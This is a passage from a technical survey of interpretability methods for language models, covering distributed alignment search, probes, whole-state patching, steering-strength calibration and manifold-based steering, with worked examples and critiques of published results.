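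Attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs. Heads matter most in tasks that move words around within a text, while MLP layers are more important for recalling facts. In the toy network, the rotation mixes three numbers inside one layer, but making the MLP direction look faithful in GPT-2 small would require mixing the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. That would obscure a distinction that researchers have found useful. This argument against mixing them rests on experience and simplicity and is not a proof. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have found whole attention heads that partly cancel each other.

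A stronger reason is that such directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so some pattern in its hidden activations will usually separate the two values of the concept, even within the null space of its output weights. Those weights can also produce any direction in the residual stream, including the one that later components read. Adding the first pattern to a hidden activation pattern that produces this direction gives a direction that works when patched, regardless of what the layer normally does. It would be surprising if every such layer took part in every task.

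They tested this by replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. To avoid damaging the model, they kept the real layer's output and added only the change that a patch made to the random layer's output. DAS still found a direction, and it had a larger effect than the one in the real layer, even though the random layer had never learned anything about names. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this experiment, although it is the best evidence that a successful patch in this layer reflects the layer's position in the network more than what the layer has learned.

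### What survives

Both sides expect these directions to be common, and neither thinks that the MLP in layer 8 normally conveys the position of the name. Wu and colleagues conclude from their own measurements that MLP activations carry hardly any information about it. If a working direction is likely to exist whether or not a layer takes part in a task, finding one is weak evidence that the layer does, whatever one calls the direction.

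Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with a null space does not make a direction wrong, and that a successful patch within one layer need not have a unique explanation. Requiring high interchange accuracy, as they do, would also have prevented a false conclusion in GPT-2 small, but it does not prevent such conclusions in general. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network always gives the right answer, and DAS often succeeded through the pathways that Liu and Chen had planted.

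They also say that a well-supported example would be evidence of latent causal structure. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, consider the choice between "illusion" and "latent structure" a matter of interpretation, and suggest measuring how much of an effect the network produces when the whole state is patched. The two readings are different claims, however, because latent structure concerns what the model could do after an edit, while a mechanism, in the sense used here, has to operate on ordinary inputs.

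In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which patching makes an unused feature appear to control a model's output. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later in the model. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Patching along an equal mix of the two, from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", moves the activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The model now prefers "are" to "is", as if the subject's gender controlled the number of the verb.

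This connection is false as a claim about English grammar, and the model is constructed so that it never makes it. The number direction is not dormant either, because it varies on ordinary inputs. The patch gives it an ordinary value here, so a check for unusual values along that direction would miss the problem. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible version of DAS than usual and found similar false connections in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

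Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking its results by other means. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a given word goes through the residual stream, so a signal cannot bypass a patch there as it can bypass one in an MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the toy network, that criterion would exclude (1, 1, 0)/√2, because x can also be read from the rest of the activation. But it would exclude (0, 0, 1) for the same reason, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal.

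### When a probe's direction is at risk

A probe is trained to detect a concept, not to change the output, so its training doesn't discourage it from relying on variation that later layers ignore. This is a problem when the probe relies mostly on such variation but its weights also have a small component that later layers do use. Steering along the probe then shifts the activations along that component too.

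The row-space test can't detect this when the researcher adds a fixed amount of the direction instead of patching. If a layer multiplies its activation by a matrix W, steering gives

W(h + αw) = Wh + αWw.

Removing the null-space part of w doesn't change the effect of steering, because that part contributes nothing to Ww. A more useful check compares how far steering and ordinary inputs each move the activation along the part of w that affects later layers.

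In the two-entry example, suppose later layers use only the second entry, which is pure noise, so the output never depends on the concept. The probe's smallest flip, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), still changes the output sharply because it pushes that entry far outside its usual range. Steering along the mean difference, (1, 0), would leave the output unchanged.

The mean difference is safer because, at its natural size, it changes the next layer's input by WΔμ, which is exactly the average change that accompanies the concept on ordinary inputs. It can still be misleading if that average combines quite different cases, as in the circuit that Grant and colleagues built, or if the researcher multiplies the mean difference by ten.

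Probes on an MLP's hidden activations are the most at risk of relying on dormant directions, because so many of those dimensions lie in a null space. The residual stream has no exact null space, but Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only about 1% of its dimensions, so a probe there can also rely mostly on variation that has little effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a language model in which a probe can detect how a question is morally framed, but the framing is nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the model's moral judgments and has no measurable effect on its verdicts. Steering along such a probe could still change the verdicts if the probe's weights had a small component along the judgment direction and the steering was strong enough.

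## Comparing an edit's effect with the model's own

Researchers comparing two edits usually take the one that changes the output more as the better evidence. In GPT-2 small, that rule would favour a direction in an MLP layer that removes 46.7% of a preference, although patching the whole layer removes none of it (−8%). Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole activation does, and that the excess comes largely from how researchers train the edit.

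### Two reference effects

One film review reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". A second version replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated". A model should continue the first with "great" and the second with "terrible". Let z be the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". The total effect, T, is the change in z when the second review replaces the first, with no edit to the model's activations.

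The whole-state effect is the change in z when a researcher runs the model on the first review but replaces the entire activation at some site with the activation from the second review. Whole-state patching involves no fitting, so it can transfer only what the model itself computed at that site.

The two effects are equal at a complete cut, a set of activations through which all information about the input must pass to reach the output. If a researcher replaces all of these activations with their values from the second review, the remaining computation and the output are identical to those of the run on that review. The activations at all token positions of one layer form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same length. So does the readout, the last layer's activation at the last token, from which the model computes the next word.

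Most patching experiments edit a single position, which is only a partial cut. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either the adjective or the verb at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as T, because the model still read the other word from the original review. A partial cut can also overshoot T, as in Pythia-410m, where patching both words at layer 15 produced 122% of T. A learned edit at a partial cut should therefore be compared with the whole-state effect at the same site, not with T.

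### Why a part can exceed the whole

Suppose the activation differs by Δ between the two runs, and let g be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of change in each entry. For a small change, copying the whole activation changes z by g·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so it changes z by

(g·d)(d·Δ).

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the total effect. So the effect along one direction exceeds the total exactly when the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

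With g = (2, −1) and a natural change of Δ = (1, 1), patching the whole activation changes z by 2 − 1 = 1. Patching only the first coordinate changes z by 2, twice as much, and patching only the second changes it by −1. The first-coordinate patch, (1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies along Δ, and (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to it. These parts change z by 0.5 and 1.5, so three quarters of the patch's effect comes from a movement that changing the input does not produce.

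Some directions do even better. The best one lies halfway between g and Δ, and its effect is

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖) = ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08.

This is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect, where θ is the angle between g and Δ. The multiple is 1 when g and Δ point the same way and grows without limit as θ approaches a right angle.

A possible innocent explanation is that the second coordinate carries some other feature that changes along with the concept, so leaving it out isolates the concept better. This could happen in CausalGym's agreement tasks, because their pairs change the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. Depending on the model, the median learned effect was 1.20 to 2.14 times T, against 1.17 to 2.09 with the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on the output on average. The change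 of noun therefore doesn't explain the result, although the test cannot separate number from other features of the plural form.

### What the training rewards

DAS usually learns its direction by minimising cross-entropy, which falls as the other input's answer becomes more probable. The loss keeps falling after the patch has reproduced the total effect, so training continues to push the direction towards a larger effect.

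Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at the readout, where T is the exact reference, in fourteen models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with medians between 1.64T and 3.00T depending on the model. They then trained again with the same models, sites, data and starting directions, but changed the loss to penalise the squared gap between the patch's effect and T. The median result was 3% away from T, so most of the excess must come from the original loss.

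The model still determines how large the excess can be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3T. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect found with a median error of 2% to 6%, depending on the model.

This changes how to read published rankings. On CausalGym, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score is between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of nine sizes of Pythia. DAS scores higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 comparisons, while all the other methods together do so in only 112 of 1,740. The larger score does not seem to mean that DAS isolates the concept better. If it did, DAS should also do better on selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels, but it beats whole-state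 patching there only in the two smallest models.

Tigges and colleagues reported that a DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when patched at every position of a layer. Those positions form a complete cut, so patching the whole state there scores exactly 100%. This well-known result is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%. They found no score reliably above 100% in any of seven models. The highest, 198.8% in Pythia-410m, was reliably above 100% only without a correction for the small number of prompts. The case for inflation rests instead on CausalGym and the fourteen models.

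### Sites the model does not use

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites inside six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they patched one other part of the sentence along with the site. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04T), but one in ten exceeded 0.43T.

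The loss mattered here as well. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site, it ended up close to that effect. When they aimed the same squared error at T, it overshot at most sites, because a single site normally produces only part of T. An excess does not even require training. Summed over the sites, patching along the mean difference gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. (These sums leave out one task, in which the mean difference does not determine the answer.)

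Much of the excess comes from changes in where the model attends. At "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation moved the answer by 0.09T, while the learned direction moved it by 0.86T. When the researchers held every later attention weight at its value in the unedited run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09T. The edit had made later positions attend to a word that would otherwise have received little of their attention. Across all the sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

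Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the choice of direction.
3. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

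They also advise repeating the edit with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five edited runs per pair of inputs. The table shows this check for the film review, with effects as multiples of T.

| Site | Whole state | DAS | Ratio | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none | 0.01 |
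| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A direction may hold only part of what the site contributes, so a ratio below 1, as at "sweet", does not count against it. A ratio of 1 does not prove that the direction is the right one, either. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the whole-state effect. The check adds at most one other site, so it can also underrate a site whose information matters only in combination with two or more others.

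### When the map learns the task

The rotation in DAS can only pick out flat subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some such function will match any network to any algorithm for the task. One assumption is that the activations keep all the information in the input. A flexible enough map can then compute the right answer from that information and write in whatever activation produces it.

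This also happens in practice. They used sentences about two people, like those in the GPT-2 small experiment, and an algorithm that picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer network as the map, patching produced the algorithm's answer almost every time, even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. With an ordinary rotation as the map, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

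A rotation is therefore a partial safeguard. Sutter and colleagues note that rotations sometimes score above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues explained such scores by saying that a patch can "put the model in a better state". That may be right, but a map that has learned part of the task would also produce them.

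Testing on new material helps if the material is different enough. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested them on different names. The inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe is harder to expose because a direction can overshoot on every name. In the two-name version of this task, DAS still exceeded T on unfamiliar sentence templates in all 13 models they tested.

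### A probe's effect depends on the dose

Researchers fit a probe to labels, so its training does not reward a large effect on the output, and patching along it has a correspondingly modest effect. CausalGym's released code mixed up token positions on 19 of its 29 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, the probes in five Pythia models scored a median of 96% to 100% of the whole-state score on those tasks, and the mean difference scored 96% to 98%.

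Patching along a direction moves the activation by d·Δ, a distance fixed by the two inputs. Steering moves it by α, a distance fixed by the researcher. For small edits the effect of steering is

α(g·d),

which grows in proportion to α. In the example with g = (2, −1), steering along the first coordinate changes z by 2 when α = 1, the natural distance, and by 20 when α = 10. The total effect is still 1. Almost any direction has some small component along g, so almost any direction will look effective at a high enough dose. A researcher who raises α until the behaviour appears is doing by hand what cross-entropy does in DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching and not steering, and they caution that their figures do not carry over. The algebra does, at least for small edits.

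For larger edits, the effect is no longer linear. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering with a mean difference in a simplified language model. As α increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than words that express it, which leaves a useful middle range. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few words. The peaks occur at different values of α for different prompts. Very large values are also less trustworthy in a real transformer because the model rescales its activation to a standard size before computing the next word, so when αv is much larger than h, almost nothing of h remains. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes the result as a limit that no longer depends on the prompt. Outputs near that limit therefore reveal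 little about how the model handles a particular prompt.

### Choosing the steering strength

A researcher can usefully compare an edit's size with the natural spread along the direction. The researcher computes d·h for texts with and without the concept, then measures the edit in units of the gap between the two averages. The standard deviation within each group shows how much d·h varies among texts of the same kind.

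*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better where the gap was large relative to the spread. *Genesis Steering* (2026) steers with differences between refusing and complying activations. The median prompt flipped at 0.7 to 2.5 times the full mean difference, depending on the vector, model and prompt set. Those doses are close to natural, unlike the doses Shih and colleagues tested with function vectors.

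Raw steering strengths can be misleading to compare. *Genesis Steering* points out that the distance needed to flip a prompt hardly varied between vectors, so if researchers multiply raw vectors by a coefficient, longer vectors look more efficient only because of their length. Comparing raw doses across models is even less reliable, since the scales in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* ran from 13 to 4,096. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took its direction from the last token but set the strength by the average length of activations at all positions, including the padding in short prompts. Its doses therefore have no fixed relation to the natural gap at the token where it found the direction.

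A natural dose can still have an unnatural effect, so the researcher should also change the input itself and measure T and the whole-state effect on the same prompts. The researcher should then report the steering effect at a dose of one gap, divided by the whole-state effect. If the behaviour appears only at a dose of five gaps, the experiment shows only how the model behaves at that dose.

The two experiments by Shih and colleagues gave very different results on this comparison. In the state-tracking task, replacing the token's entire activation with the average for the flipped state worked no better than editing the small subspace, so the small edit had about as much effect as editing the whole site could. With function vectors, copying in the correct prompt's activation at only the steered layer produced 1.4% (Qwen) and −1.5% (Llama) of the effect of copying it in at every remaining layer,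 far less than the vectors themselves produced. By the third step of the check, the Llama result is no evidence that the model normally uses that site for translation. The information might still reach the output through several positions together, which a patch at one token would miss.

Testing a steering strength on held-out examples does not replace comparing the edit's effect with the model's own. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) steers along a logistic-regression probe, chooses the strength by accuracy on half of its data and reports results on the other half. This guards against a strength that happens to suit particular questions, but one that pushes too hard on every question will also do so on the held-out half, just as DAS's excess effect persisted on new templates.

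The smallest flip in the two-entry example, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), shows why both comparisons matter. It moves the probe's reading exactly as far as the natural change to (−1, 0) does, so its dose is one gap and it passes a check of the spread along the probe. Only comparing its effect with that of a natural change of input separates two possible models. One computes h₁ − h₂, so the edit and the natural change have the same effect and the ratio is 1. In the other, the output comes only from the hidden unit ReLU(h₂ − 0.5), so the edit has an effect and the natural change has none.

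## Keeping edits within the range of natural activations

The smallest flip in the two-entry example, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), misleads because ordinary inputs almost never produce (0, 1). Researchers can try to prevent this by allowing only edits that end near natural activations. They can project the edited activation back towards natural activations, search inside a generative model, follow a curve fitted through natural activations, or penalise unnatural results while training the edit. Each method needs a description of where natural activations lie and fails where that description is wrong.

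### Projecting the edit back

A projection uses a sample of natural activations to define a set of points that count as natural, then moves the edited activation to the nearest point in that set. Grant and colleagues mention two choices for the set: the convex hull of the target class, or a flat subspace fitted to nearby natural activations.

Projecting onto a flat subspace and projecting onto a convex hull give different results in the two-entry example. Unfavourable activations all lie on the line h₁ − h₂ = −1, and so does the edited activation (0, 1), so projecting onto the line leaves it unchanged. The convex hull of activations from a sample of unfavourable reviews covers only a segment of that line. If the noise in the sample never exceeds 0.3, the nearest point in the hull is (−0.7, 0.3), which is unusual but natural.

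However, the convex hull of natural activations can include points that no input produces. In the ReLU circuit, projection moved both edits to one such point, a midpoint. Similarly, if a model's activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the hull includes the circle's centre, which doesn't represent any day.

A projection may also undo the edit altogether. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of letters by a known procedure, so they could project any adversarial example onto the nearest image that the procedure can produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold of such images at nearly a right angle. However, the projection could not have landed on a different letter, because they held the letter and font fixed. On handwritten characters, they approximated the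 manifold with a flat subspace through each image's 50 nearest neighbours and got a similar result.

### Searching inside a generative model

Researchers who explain image classifiers often avoid unnatural results by changing the space they search. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code z and decodes it as D(z). The method adjusts z by gradient descent until the classifier gives D(z) a probability near 0.5. Because the autoencoder was trained on real data, its outputs tend to look real.

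In one example, a classifier gave a loan a 98% chance of default. Searching the applicant's features directly lowered this to 49%, partly by raising the applicant's income from $88,800 to $177,800. The search through codes reached 47% with an income of $99,000 and a somewhat better credit score.

On images of fours and nines, the altered pixels scored 0.133 for typicality with the code search and 0.105 with a plain search over pixels. But a pixel search that scaled each change by the pixel's natural spread, as Wachter and colleagues had recommended, scored 0.131. The measure also scores each pixel separately, so it can't detect unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

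A search through codes can still go wrong, because nothing keeps z near the codes of real inputs. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, address this with a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place. Their decoder outputs both a prediction μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to grow away from the training data. The metric is

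M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the tables of slopes of μ and σ. A small step Δ has length √(ΔᵀMΔ), so a step is long if it changes the decoded input a lot or if the decoder's uncertainty rises sharply along it. The search follows M⁻¹ times the usual gradient, which turns it away from such steps.

On an artificial surface with a hole in it, ordinary search through the codes went straight across the hole, while the new metric penalized crossing it. On census records, after 150 steps without extra constraints, ordinary search left the altered records an average of 0.41 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.05 for the new metric. The success rates were almost the same, at 99% and 97%. The constraint is soft, so a path can still leave the data if the classifier's gradient is strong enough. Pegios and colleagues tested the metric on synthetic and tabular data, which have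 far fewer dimensions than a language model's activations.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built a generative model for activations themselves. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on a billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer of Llama. To correct a steered activation z₀, they rescale it and mix it with random noise ε,

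z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

and then remove the noise in 20 small steps. The model has learned to turn noisy vectors into natural activations, so it should keep the broad content of the edit and repair the details. With t = 0.5, this gave a better trade-off between fluency and the strength of the concept, both for sparse-autoencoder directions and for directions that represent personas. These steering vectors often had to be as long as the activation itself, so there was plenty to repair.

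The noise level t sets how much of the edit the correction keeps. When t is near 0, the unnatural parts of the edit remain, and when t = 1, the result does not depend on the edit at all. The correction also slightly changes unsteered activations. Applying it to ordinary activations in Llama-8B raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder.

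A more basic limit is that the diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, without the surrounding text. It therefore can't detect when an activation that would be natural in a recipe is unnatural in the middle of a proof.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

A realistic edit can still exploit a classifier. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that one method of searching for explanations inside a generative model has the same objective as an attack method. Stutz and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They define these as realistic inputs that the classifier gets wrong, even though the true class is still the most probable one given the input.

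To find adversarial examples that still look like real inputs, Stutz and colleagues encode an image as z and search for a small change ζ, with every entry between −0.3 and 0.3, that maximises the classifier's error on the decoded image D(z + ζ). They train a separate decoder for each class, so that decoding an altered code for an 8 should still give an 8. The attacks they found made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as simply generalisation errors, meaning real-looking inputs that the classifier has not learned to handle.

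The same can happen with a probe. In the earlier example where a third entry records a review's length, a probe that reads only this entry detects sentiment fairly well, because favourable reviews tend to be longer. Replacing a long favourable review's activation with that of a short favourable review flips the probe's output. The new activation is natural, but the sentiment has not changed. Staying on the manifold therefore protects better against hidden pathways than against a bad probe. Stutz and colleagues could use the class labels of images to keep the true class fixed. A researcher editing activations would have to trust the labels attached to the text, which the edited activations may no longer match.

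### Steering along a fitted curve

A concept with many ordered values, such as the days of the week, allows a more specific description of natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They used similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each task they

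1. recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network, and kept the 64 directions in which it varied most;
2. averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, giving one point per day, month, letter or age;
3. fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through these points in order, and joined its ends for days and months;
4. replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along the curve between two answers.

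They call this manifold steering and compared it with moving in a straight line between the same two averages.

To see why the two might differ, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, so it is roughly the same distance from every day. Reusing the Monday-to-Thursday difference as a steering vector can take the activation even further from the circle. Adding it to Saturday's activation should give Tuesday, but the result is 2.19 from the centre.

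Steering along the fitted curve moved the model's probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. When steering followed the straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day near the middle of the line.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities. At each step, they compared the steered output p with the nearest point q on this curve by computing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. They called the sum over the whole path its energy. A path with lower energy has more natural outputs.

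They also ran the test in reverse. They started from a path along the natural outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether these lay near the activation curve. They measured this with an R², which is 1 if the activations lie exactly on the curve.

| Task | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, straight line | R², reverse search | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
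| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is more interesting because it could have failed. If many unnatural activations also give natural outputs, the search need not return to the curve. This seems to have been a problem. For months, letters and ages, the researchers penalised activations of unusual length to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". They also confined it to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. These constraints helped the search recover the curve. The result for days, which needed no length penalty, is the cleanest. It is good evidence that the curve matters, but it doesn't show that natural outputs require natural activations.

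Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small model to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions blurred the car or placed it ambiguously, while steering along a fitted curve moved it smoothly up the hill. Distances along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with distances along the output curve. This is weak evidence because they computed the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the activation's distance to average activations along the same curve. The blurred frames are more convincing because they come from the model's own decoder.

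### Whether the curve makes the difference

The comparison between straight-line and curved steering was uneven. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. Curved steering replaced only the activation's components along the 64 main directions and kept the rest. Some of the straight line's unnatural outputs may come from losing the prompt-specific information rather than from the line's shape.

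Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran both methods inside the same 64 directions, on the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the difference almost vanished. They also tried a method of their own that needs no labelled prompts and no order for the answers. It trains an encoder so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two prompts. A path's length is then the sum over its steps Δ of

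√(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²),

where J is the encoder's table of slopes and ε is a small constant. A numerical search finds the shortest path between two average activations.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, learned path | Final probability of target, straight line or curve | Final probability of target, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
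| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The straight line and the curve nearly tied because neither moved the model very far. On the days task, both ended with the target day as the model's top answer only 29% of the time, so there was little steering to compare for naturalness. Wurgaft and colleagues had found that the same kind of curve moved the model steadily from day to day, and it is unclear why the results disagree.

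The learned path steered more strongly on every task, but this time the comparison favored it, because it replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation while the other methods replaced only the 64 main directions. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their encoder to those 64 directions, none of the 22 versions they tried steered better than the straight line. They acknowledge the imbalance and list testing a straight line through the full space as a follow-up.

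That control matters for another of their results. For paths between days, they also computed the exact effect of each step on the output, using the rest of the language model instead of the encoder. The new paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may approximate the exact calculation very well, or both sets of paths may be close to straight.

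The learned metric also has a different aim from the one Pegios and colleagues use. It measures how much a step changes the output, so steps that leave the output unchanged add almost nothing to a path's length. The length includes no penalty for unnatural activations.

### Curved steering for broader traits

*Curveball Steering* applies the idea to traits such as power-seeking, which have no obvious order of values. It expands each activation into products of two or three of its entries, a method called polynomial kernel PCA, and finds the main directions of variation among those products. It then steers along the difference between the class averages in this expanded space and maps the result back. If φ is the map into the expanded space and ψ the map back, the steered activation is

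ψ(φ(h) + αv) + [h − ψ(φ(h))].

The bracket restores whatever the two maps lose, so α = 0 leaves h unchanged.

The map back to activations can only be approximate. For an activation with two entries, (1, 0) gives h₁² = 1, h₂² = 0 and h₁h₂ = 0, while (0, 1) gives 0, 1 and 0. Halfway between them, both squares are 0.5 and the product is 0. No activation has these values, because two nonzero entries can't have a product of zero. The method therefore has to choose a nearby activation. It then adds a correction calculated at the starting point, which may not be right for the point where the edit ends.

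Across eight traits in two small models, curved steering had a larger effect than the mean difference in 10 of 16 comparisons, a smaller effect in five and the same effect in one. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of choosing answers that accept human correction by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for the mean difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised ratings of rudeness by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for the mean difference. These figures measure how strongly each method changes behaviour and, as with DAS, a larger effect is not evidence that the edit is more natural. The direct evidence on naturalness comes from artificial data on curved surfaces, where curved steering strayed about a third as far from the surface as straight steering when the curvature was high.

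As evidence that real activations are curved, the paper reports the ratio of the distance between activations along a learned manifold to the straight-line distance between them, which was often well above 1. But it measures the first distance in units of the activations and the second in units of a compressed code, so a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even on a flat surface.

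Curvature also varies. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of steering between personas, the curved and straight paths nearly coincided for pairs of personas where the manifold was locally flat. The choice of path also matters only if the edit stops partway along it. In the experiments on days and months, both paths start and end at the same averages, so a researcher who moves the whole way in one step gains nothing from the curve. In the two-entry example, the concept is always +1 or −1, and there are no natural activations between the two groups for a curve to follow.

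### Penalising unnatural edits during training

Grant and colleagues adapted the counterfactual latent loss, the penalty they add to DAS training, from earlier work by Grant. The researcher supplies a hypothesis about which variables the model uses and labels natural activations with their values. For each edit, the method averages the natural activations that have exactly the values the edit should produce. With ĥ for the edited activation and c for this average, the penalty is

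½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ (ĥ·c)/(‖ĥ‖‖c‖),

which falls as ĥ gets closer to c and points in a more similar direction. Adding a small multiple of this to the DAS loss in the Alpaca price task reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between edited and natural activations, and the patches produced the predicted answer as often as before.

Grant and colleagues then tested a version that applies the penalty only within the subspaces for the hypothesised variables. They made artificial activations with two meaningful features, one with two values and one with five, plus 16 dimensions of noise. They then trained a small network to recognise the ten combinations. Ordinary DAS gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.032 along the two features. Training with the penalty alone reduced this to 0.007, with the same or slightly better accuracy on held-out classes (99.9% against 99.7%). This version never uses the network's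 output, so its training also does not reward exaggerating the edit's effect.

More natural edits also transferred better. The researchers divided the ten classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained on one group and tested on the other. Across 30 results, larger divergence in training correlated with lower accuracy on the other group (R² = 0.73). This doesn't establish that divergence caused the failures, because the penalty may improve transfer for other reasons.

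The penalty's target is an average, which may lie outside the intended class. In the ReLU circuit, a strong penalty would pull edits towards the same midpoint as the projection did, and the circuit does not assign that midpoint to class A. The method also needs natural examples of the combination of values that the edit is meant to create, and sometimes none exist.

### What the fitted shape assumes

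A cubic spline will pass through any set of points in any order, so a curve that fits the average activations for letters is no evidence that the model arranges letters along a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves supplied the order for letters and ages. For days and months, they read each point's position from its angle in the plane of the two main directions of variation, but they chose to make the curve a closed loop.

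These choices affect the results. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve correlated at 0.999 for both letters and ages. Both distances add up steps between the same values in the same order, so they would correlate strongly whenever the steps are roughly similar in length, even if the curves had little else in common. A curve that must pass through every average can also pick up noise. In the experiment by Oozeer and colleagues, the curve through 91 ages wound so much that the model's output travelled 15 times as far as it did along the straight line.

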